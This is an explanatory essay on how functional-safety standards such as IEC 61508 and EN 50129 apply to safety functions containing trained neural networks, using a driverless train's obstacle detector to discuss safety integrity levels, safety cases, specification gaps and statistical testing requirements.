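# Proof of safety for safety functions that contain AI, and whether formal verification can replace it

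## Safety functions and what a proof of safety contains

A driverless train has to detect a person, an animal or a fallen tree on the track and brake before reaching it. Engineers call this a safety function because it brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular danger arises. Trains, aircraft, industrial robots and chemical plants depend on such functions. A manufacturer normally has to supply a proof of safety, also known as a safety case, before putting one into service. This is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

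Engineers developed the rules for these arguments with relays, electronics and hand-written programs in mind. A neural network that has learned to recognise obstacles from example images is a different kind of component, and nobody has yet settled how to argue for its safety. One idea is to use formal verification, which shows mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. Whether that could replace a proof of safety depends on what a proof of safety has to contain.

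### The train and its hazard

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics and software that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998 and that many industries have since adapted. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) reproduces the standard's definition of a safety function, which ties the function to a safe state of the "equipment under control" and to one specific hazardous event. In the example, the equipment under control is the train.

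A hazard is a potential source of harm, but it causes no harm until something exposes people to it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a compendium for engineering students in Norway, gives the example of a washing machine, where the hazard is the rotating drum and the hazardous event is someone opening the door while it turns. For the train, the hazard is a heavy vehicle moving at speed, and the hazardous event is an obstacle in its path. The safe state for this event is standstill, but a train that catches fire in a tunnel may be safer if it keeps moving. This is one reason engineers define a safe state for each safety function separately.

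The function includes every step from sensing to braking. Cameras or other sensors observe the track, a computer decides whether something is in the way, and the brakes act on the decision. On an ordinary main line, the driver observes and decides by looking out of the window. If AI takes over, the trained component (the part whose behaviour comes from data instead of a programmer) would usually come between the sensors and the brakes, turning images into a judgement about obstacles. It is a small part of the equipment, but if its judgement is wrong, the function fails even when the brakes work perfectly.

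### From a risk analysis to a safety integrity level

How reliable the function has to be depends on the risk without it. Analysts estimate how often the hazardous event would occur and how bad the outcome would be, then compare this with the risk that the operator or the regulator is willing to tolerate. The ratio is the risk reduction factor. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once in five years, and the owner tolerates this once in 10,000 years:

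risk reduction factor = (1/5 per year) ÷ (1/10,000 per year) = 2,000

A safety function that has to provide all of that risk reduction alone may fail on at most one in 2,000 demands, a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻⁴. If a mechanical relief valve provides part of the reduction, the electronic function can be less reliable.

The same arithmetic applies to a train, but someone has to supply the frequencies and the tolerable level, which is harder to supply. Lundteigen points out that any threshold implies that some deaths are acceptable, however rare. *Methods for Ensuring and Proving Functional Safety of Automatic Train Operation Systems* (Shubinsky, Rozenberg and Schäbe, 2024) describes a German project in which the tolerable level can be set either by an explicit analysis of accident scenarios with a scoring matrix or by comparison with a reference system.

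IEC 61508 then sorts the required reliability into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. It uses one scale for functions that are needed less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that are needed more often or work all the time.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
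| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

On the demand scale, a SIL 1 function may fail in fewer than one in ten emergencies, and a SIL 4 function in fewer than one in 10,000. The train has to watch the track continuously, so the hourly scale fits it better. On that scale, SIL 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of non-stop running. SIL 4 allows less than one in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years. Even at that upper limit, a fleet of 1,000 trains running non-stop would have a dangerous failure about every eleven years.

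Some industries refuse to use SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a system to that standard, but Lundteigen notes that many railway signalling functions meet it. Shubinsky and colleagues give SIL 2 as the typical requirement for automatic train operation. They also give SIL 2 for shunting in stations, which they attribute to the low speed of the trains.

The SIL applies to the function, regardless of the technology that carries it out. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) treat the control system as a black box. The consequences of a missed obstacle are the same whether the box contains relays, a program or a neural network, so the method for finding the SIL is the same too. They add that the way an assessor checks that the box achieves the SIL may differ.

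### Random and systematic failures

Engineers can measure or calculate the figures in the table for some parts of the train, but not all. They do so for equipment that has random failures, such as a connector working loose, a valve corroding or a chip burning out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail this way, but across many identical parts these failures occur at a fairly steady rate, and engineers use that rate in a formula.

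For a single component with hidden faults that only a periodic test brings to light, the main term is short:

probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any point between two tests, so on average it has been present for half the interval. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the example of a pressure transmitter with a λ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and one test a year. The result is about 2.2 × 10⁻³, or one failed demand in roughly 460.

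The example then covers a complete function with three transmitters, of which two must agree, duplicated electronics and two shutdown valves. Its calculated risk reduction factor is 777. A more cautious allowance for faults that hit several identical parts at once lowers this to 717, and also allowing for faults that the yearly test misses lowers it to 295. All three figures are for the same equipment and fall within SIL 2, but they show how much even a respectable hardware calculation depends on assumptions about maintenance.

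Systematic failures, by contrast, come from mistakes in the specification, design, software or installation, and they recur whenever the conditions that trigger them recur. If a programmer mixes up two units in the calculation of the braking distance, every train with that software will brake too late in the same situation, whether on its first day or after ten years. Adding a second computer with the same program does not prevent this, because it produces the same error at the same moment.

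This is why conventional software gets no failure rate of its own. A program does not wear out, and given the same inputs and internal state it produces the same output, right or wrong. A faulty program does fail with some frequency in service, but that frequency depends on how often the triggering situation occurs, and it would change if the train moved to another line. If the engineers knew which situation triggered the failure, they would correct the program instead of giving it a failure rate. According to Braband and Schäbe, safety engineers usually regard software as deterministic, with systematic errors only, and rely on the development rules of the standards to reduce these errors to an acceptable level.

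The rules get stricter as the SIL rises. IEC 61508 contains tables that grade each technique for each SIL, from mandatory through "highly recommended" and "recommended" down to "not recommended". AI itself is graded "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward. Programmers should use certified compilers and avoid language features that make code hard to check, such as unconditional jumps and recursion. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard also highly recommends automatic analysis of error-prone parts of the language. Reviews and tests accompany every stage. According to Lundteigen, the aim is to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible relative to the SIL.

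The label "SIL 4 software" describes how carefully people developed a program. Nobody has observed the program for 100 million hours to measure how often it fails. The link between careful work and rare failure is a convention, supported by experience, that engineers now accept because they have no better measure. Until the 1980s, simple relays carried out the safety logic in industrial plants. When programmable controllers arrived, many specialists doubted that anyone could use them for safety. They argued that software was hard to inspect and that a fault might lie hidden for years before some unusual condition triggered it. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to answer them.

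The answer assumes that people can read the program, trace each part to a requirement and predict what it will do. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes traditional safety arguments as relying on this deterministic operation and identifies a gap where a system contains AI.

### The parts of a safety case

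For railway signalling electronics in Europe, the standard EN 50129 prescribes the form of the argument. The contents list in the Austrian edition from OVE (2019) shows a whole clause on the structure of the safety case. A Japanese guide to that clause, *EN 50129:2018（IEC 62425:2007） セーフティケースについて*, sets out six parts, which would look roughly like this for the obstacle detector:

- The definition of the system, including its boundaries and versions. The Irish rail regulator CRR asks applicants to identify the subsystem precisely, together with its interfaces to the rest of the railway.
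- The quality management report, with evidence that the maker worked in an orderly way: who was responsible, how the company controlled changes, how it trained its people.
- The safety management report, which shows that the maker identified the hazards, planned its safety work and then did it.
- The technical safety report. Railway News' *Europe’s EN 50129* lists hazard analyses, studies of how each component can fail, test reports and calculations as its core.
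- References to the safety cases of related equipment. The detector is no use without brakes, so its case leans on theirs.
- The conclusion that the system meets its safety requirements.

A new edition of the standard appeared in 2026. It still specifies a structured safety case, according to a standards seller's summary, iTeh's *EN 50129:2026* (2026). The older edition was withdrawn on 2 June 2026, according to its Estonian entry, EVS (2018), but makers can still use it to show conformity with European railway law until the EU publishes the corresponding change.

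Two of the six parts concern the way people worked and contain no direct evidence about the train. This follows from the treatment of systematic failures. If nobody can measure a program's failure rate, the record of its development has to replace the measurement. Shubinsky and colleagues want to rely on this record even more for automatic train operation, where changing parameters and a distributed architecture make the technical evidence less conclusive. They may be right that it raises confidence. But for a trained component, the record is only as strong as the connection between the process and the result, because a company can follow an exemplary process and still train a network on too few pictures of snow.

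A safety case also has conditions of use. The maker claims safety for certain speeds, types of track, weather and light, which together form the operating domain, and for a certain way of maintaining the equipment. Railway engineers call the resulting obligations safety-related application conditions. If the detector's case assumes clean camera lenses, the operator has to keep them clean, or the argument no longer holds. Braband and Schäbe expect that makers of AI systems may need such rules for the system's operating environment, because its training data have to resemble the situations it will meet.

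Finally, somebody who did not build the system has to examine the argument. In the process industry, where Lundteigen's examples come from, an assessment before start-up is mandatory, and an outside company often carries it out. The assessors conduct interviews and review documents, checking the main ones by sampling. One or two people may need a few days to prepare and a day or two for the visit. They do not repeat the maker's work, so their approval is a judgement that the argument is sound and that the sampled evidence supports it.

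### Verification, validation and the word "proof"

A proof of safety involves two kinds of checking, verification and validation, whose names are easy to confuse. In verification, engineers check the output of each development step against what the previous step called for, such as the design against the specification and the code against the design. In validation, they check whether the finished system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Railway News sums up validation as the question "Are we building the right product?" and adds that a team independent of the designers has to answer it.

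Suppose the specification requires the program to brake for every solid object above a certain size that lies between the rails, and the engineers verify that it always does. Then an overhead line comes down and hangs in front of the train at windscreen height. The program does not brake, because the line does not lie between the rails. Only validation, or a better hazard analysis at the start, could have caught this gap in the specification.

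Formal verification belongs to the first kind of checking. Engineers write the specification in mathematical form, and software then searches for either a formal proof that the program meets it in every case the specification covers or a counterexample. The great attraction of a proof is that it covers all these cases, while tests only sample them. Formal verification has a modest place in the existing rules. In one of the tables that Lundteigen reproduces, formal methods are one of six measures from which developers must pick at least one, and they are never graded above "recommended", even at SIL 4. A maker can therefore complete a safety case for conventional equipment without a formal proof.

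The term "proof of safety" can be confusing, partly because it translates the German *Sicherheitsnachweis*. A *Nachweis* is a demonstration by evidence, such as one presents to an authority. The German word for a mathematical proof is *Beweis*. A proof of safety is an argued case about a physical system in a particular use, and it includes judgements about tolerable risk, maintenance and human conduct that no program specification contains. A formal proof can be part of the evidence, possibly a very strong part.

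### Four places for AI

How much of this applies to AI depends on how the AI is used. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three uses, and a fourth is common enough in practice to include with them.

AI can be part of the safety function itself. For example, a network classifies the track as clear or blocked, and its output determines whether the train brakes. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a German commentary on the technical report, notes that the report treats this use as highly critical, but criticises the ranking for leaving out the actual risk of the whole system. The criticism seems fair, because missing an obstacle is much more dangerous at 200 kilometres per hour than at walking pace.

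AI can also run equipment that a conventional safety function guards. For example, a learned controller might choose a train's speed to save energy, while an ordinary train protection system forces a stop if the train goes too fast or passes the point where its permission to travel ends. The controller can then make mistakes without causing harm, provided the protection system can detect them. However, this kind of system has no information about obstacles such as a fallen tree, so it does not prevent the train from hitting them.

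When AI only advises, a person remains responsible. For example, a display may warn the driver of something on the track, but the driver, who is watching anyway, decides what to do. Braband and Schäbe expect that such an assistance system normally needs no SIL, provided that a human can always override it.

AI can also help to design the safety function without any learned component having to run on the train. For instance, it can propose test cases or draft code that engineers then check by the usual means.

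*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written at the train maker Alstom, reports that the railway industry currently applies AI only where safety does not depend on it, and attributes this to strict standards and regulations. If a neural network's output directly stops the train, its maker needs a safety case that covers the network. If there is also a guard, an alert driver or a thorough check of the finished design, some of the burden of proof shifts to that safeguard. How much of it shifts, and what kind of proof does each arrangement then need?

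## Why a trained component does not fit the usual proof

The maker has the most to prove when the network's output decides whether the train brakes. If a conventional program did this job, an assessor could follow a chain of documents from the hazard down to single lines of code, because people first wrote down what the program should do and then wrote the code to do it. People neither specify nor write a trained component in the usual sense.

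A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable values, called weights. Developers collect images, label each one by whether it shows a person on the track, and let a computer adjust the weights until the formula's answers match the labels as closely as possible. Then they freeze the weights and install the network. *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022) covers only networks that stay frozen in service, because continued learning would make the problem far more complicated.

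### From the requirement to the line of code

For an ordinary train protection system, the requirement can be complete: the system applies the emergency brake when the measured speed exceeds the permitted speed by more than a stated margin. The requirement for the obstacle detector, "detect a person on the track", does not define what counts as a person or what a person looks like to a camera. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that ISO 26262, the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, assumes a complete specification at this stage.

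In the next step, design, engineers divide a conventional program into units with separate jobs, such as reading the speed or looking up the limit. Developers of a network choose how many layers of calculation it has and how these connect, but training determines what each layer computes. Part of the network may respond to legs, for example, without anyone having given it that task.

A code review therefore reveals little about whether a detector is good. Reviewers can read the software that runs the network, which mostly multiplies and adds, and they may find no faults in it. But the detector's quality depends on the weights, and a reviewer who looks at a table of weights can't tell that one of them should be 0.31 instead of 0.29. Salay and Czarnecki add that people could often spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector even without a specification, since everyone is an expert on what pedestrians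 look like. But they could do so only if the logic were in a form they could read.

Test coverage fails differently, because a network achieves it too easily. For the most critical aircraft software, the standard DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage, according to *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024). Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome independently. For the rule "brake if the train is too fast and nobody has overridden the system", three tests are enough: one in which both conditions hold and the train brakes, and one for each condition in which only that condition fails and the train doesn't brake. In general, N conditions need at least N + 1 tests under the strictest variant, according to *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (2025). A network contains few written decisions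 of this kind. It carries out much the same arithmetic for every image, so a handful of images can run all of its code without showing whether it recognises a child in a raincoat.

That leaves traceability, the ability to connect each piece of code to the requirement it serves. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) attributes the break in traceability to the training process and the weights, which replace source code but are not specified in the requirements document. Traceability also breaks at a higher level. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe in *The missing link* that safety cases for automated driving state their requirements for the whole vehicle, while the evidence about perception concerns the component. For example, a train must stop before it reaches a person, but a test report might state that the network found 98% of the people in a set of images. Without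 further argument, nobody knows whether the network would have found the other 2% a second later or the train would have hit them.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the verification and test methods in the software part of ISO 26262 still apply to trained components, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If a component has a specification but nobody can read its inner workings, 97% of the test methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods. If it is readable but has no specification, about half of each apply. A network that recognises people has both problems, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the test methods would apply.

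### Data in place of a specification

Two conditions from Salay and Czarnecki show where an attempt to write the missing specification fails. Their sufficient condition is that a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian. This misses a pedestrian in a wheelchair whose head is hidden behind another object. Their necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. This is very likely true, but it doesn't rule out dogs or bushes.

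More rules would help only a little, because they would all define a person in terms of legs, arms and heads, and a camera delivers just a grid of brightness values. Nobody can define a leg in brightness values, any more than they can define a person that way. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

The examples therefore have to serve as the specification. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes them as interpolation points, known values between which the network fills in the rest. It is hard to supply enough points to cover the real world. If the developers describe a scene by n yes-or-no features (snow, darkness, a curve, a person lying down), there are 2ⁿ combinations to cover. Twenty features give more than a million combinations, and each can look different in countless ways.

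Unlike a written rule, which also applies to cases nobody has seen, a data set contains only the cases somebody collected. Dangerous cases, such as a person lying on railway tracks, are often the rarest. A good result on the training images does not verify the network, because training adjusts the network until it gives that result.

Developers can recover some of what they have lost. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) suggests writing precise requirements for the data, such as which situations they must include, and checking the collection against them. Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications, for example that an answer must not change when the content of the image moves one pixel to the right:

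F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Here F is the network and g is the shift. This is a real specification, and it covers infinitely many cases. But a network that outputs "clear" for every image also satisfies it, so the specification can only supplement the examples.

Engineers can also specify how wrong the network may be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses *perception contracts*, which assign to each true state of the vehicle a set of readings that the network may return. If a car is half a metre left of the lane's centre, for example, the contract may allow any reading between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. Engineers can then prove rigorously that the car stays in its lane as long as the network keeps to the contract. However, the evidence that the network does keep to it comes from checking recorded inputs and outputs, not from a proof.

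### What people meant and what they specified

In the earlier example, the overhead line in front of the windscreen exposed a gap between what the engineers intended and what they specified. With a trained component, the behaviour that the network has learned can also differ from both the behaviour that people want and the behaviour that the requirements and data describe. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the mismatches between these three as safety concerns in their own right. The lack of an explicit specification makes the safety case hard, but as the paper fairly points out, developers choose these networks precisely because they don't need one.

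*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) attributes what it calls the "semantic gap" to the transfer of complex perception from an accountable person to a machine. A railway can tell a driver to watch the track and rely on the driver to know what that includes, but a network needs a narrower requirement. In one of the guide's examples, the goal of identifying pedestrians becomes a rule that each rectangle the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest rectangle that contains the whole pedestrian. Engineers can test this, but a network that draws no rectangles also complies, so they need a separate requirement about missed people, and probably several more.

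The gap can cause an accident even when nothing breaks. For example, the camera may work and the computer may calculate correctly, but the train still doesn't stop. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, which addresses what *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes as functional insufficiencies of the system.

Closing the gap completely would still not make the system safe. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI developers commonly treat a system as safe when it does what its makers intended. The intended behavior can itself cause harm. For example, a train designed to brake as hard as it can for every object on the track may throw its standing passengers to the floor because of a plastic bag. Rueß and Burton cite a proposal to consider separately whether the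 system does what it should, whether somebody has properly captured what it should do, and whether it causes unacceptable harm.

### Fitting a curve to data

In their 2020 paper, Braband and Schäbe approach the problem from statistics. They regard machine learning as fitting a function to data, much as an engineer draws a straight line through measured points, but with far more complicated functions and much more data. They argue that an assessor should want to know the same things about a neural network as about a straight line on which safety depended.

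The example is four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. All the usual statistical measures, including the quality of the fit, agree to at least two decimal places, so anyone who sees only the numbers would think the four sets were much alike. On a graph they look completely different. In the first, the points scatter around the fitted line as they should. In the second, they lie on a curve, so a straight line is the wrong model. In the third, a single stray point tilts a line that would otherwise fit almost perfectly. In the fourth, all points but one share the same horizontal position, and that one point alone determines the slope.

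Braband and Schäbe derive four conditions from this, which carry over to the obstacle detector:

- The model must suit the problem. No amount of training turns a straight line into a curve.
- The data must represent the situations that the system will meet. A detector that has seen one winter scene among thousands of summer ones resembles the fourth collection, because everything it has learned about snow hangs on that scene.
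- There must be a way to recognise outliers and decide what to do with them. This is harder than it sounds, since a strange image may be a labelling mistake or the one example of a rare danger.
- Somebody must justify the loss function, the formula that turns wrong answers into a penalty for the training to minimise. If one image in 1,000 shows a person and every mistake costs the same, a network that always answers "clear" is right 99.9% of the time.

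The first condition has some support from a theorem that a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if the layer is large enough. However, Braband and Schäbe note that one would have to justify assuming that a continuous function separates the real cases, and they doubt that a general argument for this exists. The theorem also shows only that a suitable network exists, so it gives no assurance about the weights that training has produced.

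They point out another problem with classification. Many different boundaries can usually be drawn between the images with a person and those without. These boundaries may all sort the training images perfectly and still give different results for the next image from the train. An average score on known images can't show which boundary is the right one, just as Anscombe's summary statistics can't show the shape of his data.

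I think the comparison with line fitting raises the right questions but is less help in answering them, because an engineer can spot what is wrong on a graph of two variables but not in a million dimensions.

### Known errors

Suppose that during validation the detector misses a track worker crouching beside a grey cabinet. The network will miss him again if the engineers present the same image, and probably also if he moves his arm slightly. Braband and Schäbe say this could be called a systematic error. They ask whether a safety-critical system may enter service if its makers know that it reacts wrongly to certain inputs, even very few.

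An assessor could require a component to pass validation without a single error. Braband and Schäbe expect problems when an error later appears in trial operation or in service, as it probably will. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) likewise states that nobody can currently rule out a perception component occasionally missing an object completely. Requiring error-free validation would also reward manufacturers for choosing small, easy validation sets.

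Some networks can achieve zero errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes dividing the input range into discrete steps and checking every possible input. This works when a network receives only a few numbers. But there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible grey images of just ten by ten pixels with 256 shades, and somebody would have to supply the right answer for each.

The assessor could instead exclude the inputs on which the network fails, and similar inputs, from the operating domain. If the network fails in heavy snow, the operator can stop the service when it snows. But if it fails on an image of a track worker crouching beside a grey cabinet, no operator can write a rule to exclude that situation, and nobody knows which similar images would also cause a failure.

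The obvious repair is to retrain the network with the missed image. Unlike correcting a line of code, retraining can change weights throughout the network, so images that the old version got right need checking again. The new version also needs fresh evidence, because Braband and Schäbe require that validation data not be used in training.

What remains is to tolerate some errors and account for their frequency. Braband and Schäbe lean this way, somewhat reluctantly, and would assign the network a share of the dangerous failures that the function may have. They justify this by describing AI as non-deterministic, which fits badly with their own observation that the same image produces the same error. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, offers a clearer account. A frozen network is deterministic, and its wrong answers are systematic. The chance lies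 in which inputs arrive:

probability of a wrong answer = Σ w(x) × P(x)

The sum is over all inputs x, where P(x) is the probability that x occurs and w(x) is 1 if the network answers x wrongly and 0 otherwise. As with a faulty conventional program, the sum changes if the train moves to another line.

Khlaaf objects to any such treatment. She argues that measuring software through random failures is technically infeasible and does nothing to uncover the design problems behind the failures. The second point seems right to me, because a rate gives the frequency of errors but not their location, which sometimes matters more. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs at airports. The camera takes twelve images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and the system confirms the sign once enough of them show it. The safety target for the component allows about one failure in 5,000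 flights, and Pai calculates that the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images and still meet it. This assumes that the misses are independent, and he acknowledges that they aren't, since successive images look alike. In the extreme case, a network with that miss rate could overlook one sign in eight in all twelve images. Pai therefore uses the calculation only to set the requirement and wants engineers to verify the network with realistic, correlated images.

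*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that once people regard individual errors as inevitable, responsibility for the resulting harm can disappear. A maker who has seen the picture of the crouching worker can hardly call the worker's death random.

A system known to give some wrong answers might still enter service, but its overall accuracy is a poor basis for approving it. The assessor would need to know in which conditions the errors cluster, how often the train will meet those conditions, and what else would prevent an accident. For a high SIL, it would be hard to establish all of this from evidence about images.

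### Correct code and a wrong answer

Braband and Schäbe divide the safety case for such a system into two parts, one for the hardware and the software that runs the network, and one for the network's decisions. They consider the first part relatively easy because the software only has to implement a fairly simple formula. But a perfect result there means only that the computer evaluates the formula correctly. If the formula yields "clear" for the crouching worker, a correctly working computer will give that wrong answer every time. Somebody therefore has to check the outputs against what was really on the track.

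Some methods explain a network's individual answers by colouring the parts of an image that influenced the result, and others by producing a sentence of justification. Salay and Czarnecki accept explanations as a basis for assurance only if they reflect the network's actual calculation, and reject those that have merely learned how a person might justify the answer. Even a faithful explanation applies to only one image. If the coloured area covers the worker's legs, the engineers know why the network detected him this time, but they still have to find out whether it will detect the next worker.

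Confidence scores are more useful, but they have limits. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) builds on SafeML, a method that detects when incoming data drift away from the training data and adjusts the confidence in the network's answers. It combines this with other causes of failure in a probabilistic model, so that a vehicle can adapt while it is moving. This could help a train that runs into fog its network has never seen. It is much less likely to help with the crouching worker, who appears in good light on an ordinary stretch of line. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft landing by camera, finds that inputs outside the operating domain can usually be identified, but those that expose a fault in the network's development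 are far harder to find, especially when they lie inside the domain and resemble the training data. Somebody would still have to check a high confidence score on such an image.

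## How much testing would prove safety

An assessor who can't judge the weights can still treat the network as a black box and count its mistakes. The maker freezes the network, gives it situations it didn't see in training, and compares its answers with what was on the track. A long run of correct answers is evidence that mistakes are rare, and a short calculation shows how long the run has to be.

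### The 3/n rule

Suppose the network misjudges a randomly chosen situation with probability p. It then gets n independent situations right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If p were higher, a clean run would be even less likely. After 3,000 situations without a mistake, the maker can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the network is wrong in at most one situation in 1,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the general formula for this upper bound as ln(1/δ)/n, where n is the number of situations tested and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The value of ln(1/δ) is about 3 at 95% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

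The same reasoning applies when testing is measured in hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of t hours without one is e^(−λt), and setting this to 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/t.

If the network makes a mistake during the test, more situations are needed to prove the same bound. The bound rises to about 4.7/n with one mistake and about 6.3/n with two. These values come from the exact binomial calculation behind the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *CORE-RL* (2026) uses to certify AI controllers. The simpler textbook interval relies on a bell curve and becomes unreliable when errors are very rare. After only ten situations without a mistake, its width is zero, which would imply that the network never makes mistakes.

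The mathematics is easy, but its conditions are hard to meet. The situations have to be independent of each other and representative of the operating domain. Successive camera images aren't independent, so the 3 million that a camera takes in 83 hours, at ten a second, count as far fewer independent trials. Braband and Schäbe remark that showing the situations are representative may require engineers to analyse the data so thoroughly that they could have built a good statistical model instead of training an AI.

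Testing also requires someone to know the right answers. Braband and Schäbe suggest running the network on a train without acting on its decisions. This avoids a problem with systems that do act, which Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a vehicle brakes and no accident follows, nobody can see directly whether it needed to brake. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if it had not braked, and they can get this wrong.

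### Hours on the track

The boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2 is one dangerous failure per million hours. To show that the network stays below this rate, the maker needs 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That would take one train about 340 years, or 100 trains about 3.4 years, if they never stopped for the night or for repairs.

This table gives the test length for the least strict end of each SIL band, at 95% confidence. The last column applies the 3/n rule to functions whose limit is set per demand.

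| SIL | Failure-free hours | Time on 100 trains | Error-free demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 4 months | 30 |
| 2 | 3 million | 3.4 years | 300 |
| 3 | 30 million | 34 years | 3,000 |
| 4 | 300 million | 340 years | 30,000 |

Braband and Schäbe (2020) give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The first figure is enough to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, while the second demonstrates 10⁻⁸, the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. If both levels are measured at the same end, the required hours differ by a factor of 1,000 instead of 100, and 300,000 hours are enough to enter the SIL 1 band.

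Shubinsky and colleagues give 3 million to 30 million hours for SIL 2, which matches the two ends of that band. They state a confidence level of 90%, but the factor of 3 corresponds to a 95% level. At 90%, the range would be 2.3 million to 23 million hours. The correction makes little practical difference, since even the shorter test would take one train more than 260 years.

A network that meets the requirement can also fail such a test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing without a failure. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. The maker therefore needs either a network far better than required or time for a longer test.

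The track ahead would be empty for most of the test, so staging obstacles could shorten it. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours. It would then meet about 300 in three million hours, and if the network detects them all, the 3/n rule limits the probability of a miss to 1%. One obstacle in 10,000 hours times a 1% chance of missing it gives one missed obstacle in a million hours, the same limit as before. In principle, 300 staged obstacles could therefore replace 340 years of running. But the maker would have to know how often obstacles appear on real lines and reproduce the mix that ordinary running provides automatically, including crouching track workers.

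### A worked error budget

The network can't use up the whole permitted failure rate, because the cameras, computers and brakes can fail too. Braband and Schäbe use a deliberately simple example to show how engineers might divide that rate among the components.

A system sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. Within each class the numbers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. On the train, the number could be a score that tends to be low when there is a person on the track and high when the track is clear. The system reports "clear" whenever the score exceeds a threshold z, so the dangerous error is a person with a score above z. Its probability is:

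α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

Here m is the mean score for people, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The engineers don't know m or σ, so they estimate both from a sample and use a pessimistic bound for each. Each true value has a small probability γ of lying beyond its bound, and the total allowance for error is α + 2γ.

A SIL 1 function may fail in up to one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the AI, and split the AI's half again:

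0.05 = α + 2γ, for example with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

The threshold must then be 1.96 standard deviations above the mean. In a sample of 1,000 people, about 25 would score above it, which is enough for the engineers to check whether the bell curve fits in that range.

Braband and Schäbe leave the SIL 4 case, with its limit of 0.0001, as an exercise. The same split gives α = 0.000025 and γ = 0.0000125, which moves the threshold to 4.06 standard deviations. The pessimistic bounds raise it further. With a sample of 100 people, the threshold lies about 2.6 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean for SIL 1 and about 6 for SIL 4. Each increase in the threshold also makes the train stop more often for an empty track.

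The larger problem is that almost nobody in the sample has a score near this threshold. Engineers would need 40,000 people to expect one beyond 4.06 standard deviations. The figure of 0.000025 therefore comes almost entirely from the formula for the bell curve rather than from observation. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation looks much like a bell curve, and beyond 1.96 standard deviations it contains 2.8% of the scores instead of 2.5%. But beyond 4.06 it contains 0.064% instead of 0.0025%, which is six times the whole SIL 4 limit.

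A sample of a few thousand would probably expose a logistic distribution, because the two curves also differ slightly in the middle. A rare subgroup is harder to find. Suppose one person in 5,000 crouches beside a grey cabinet and always gets a high score. This alone would cause twice as many failures as SIL 4 permits, yet a sample of 1,000 people has an 82% chance of containing nobody like that. Engineers who don't want to assume a shape for the curve have to go back to counting, which requires 120,000 independent encounters without an error (3/0.000025).

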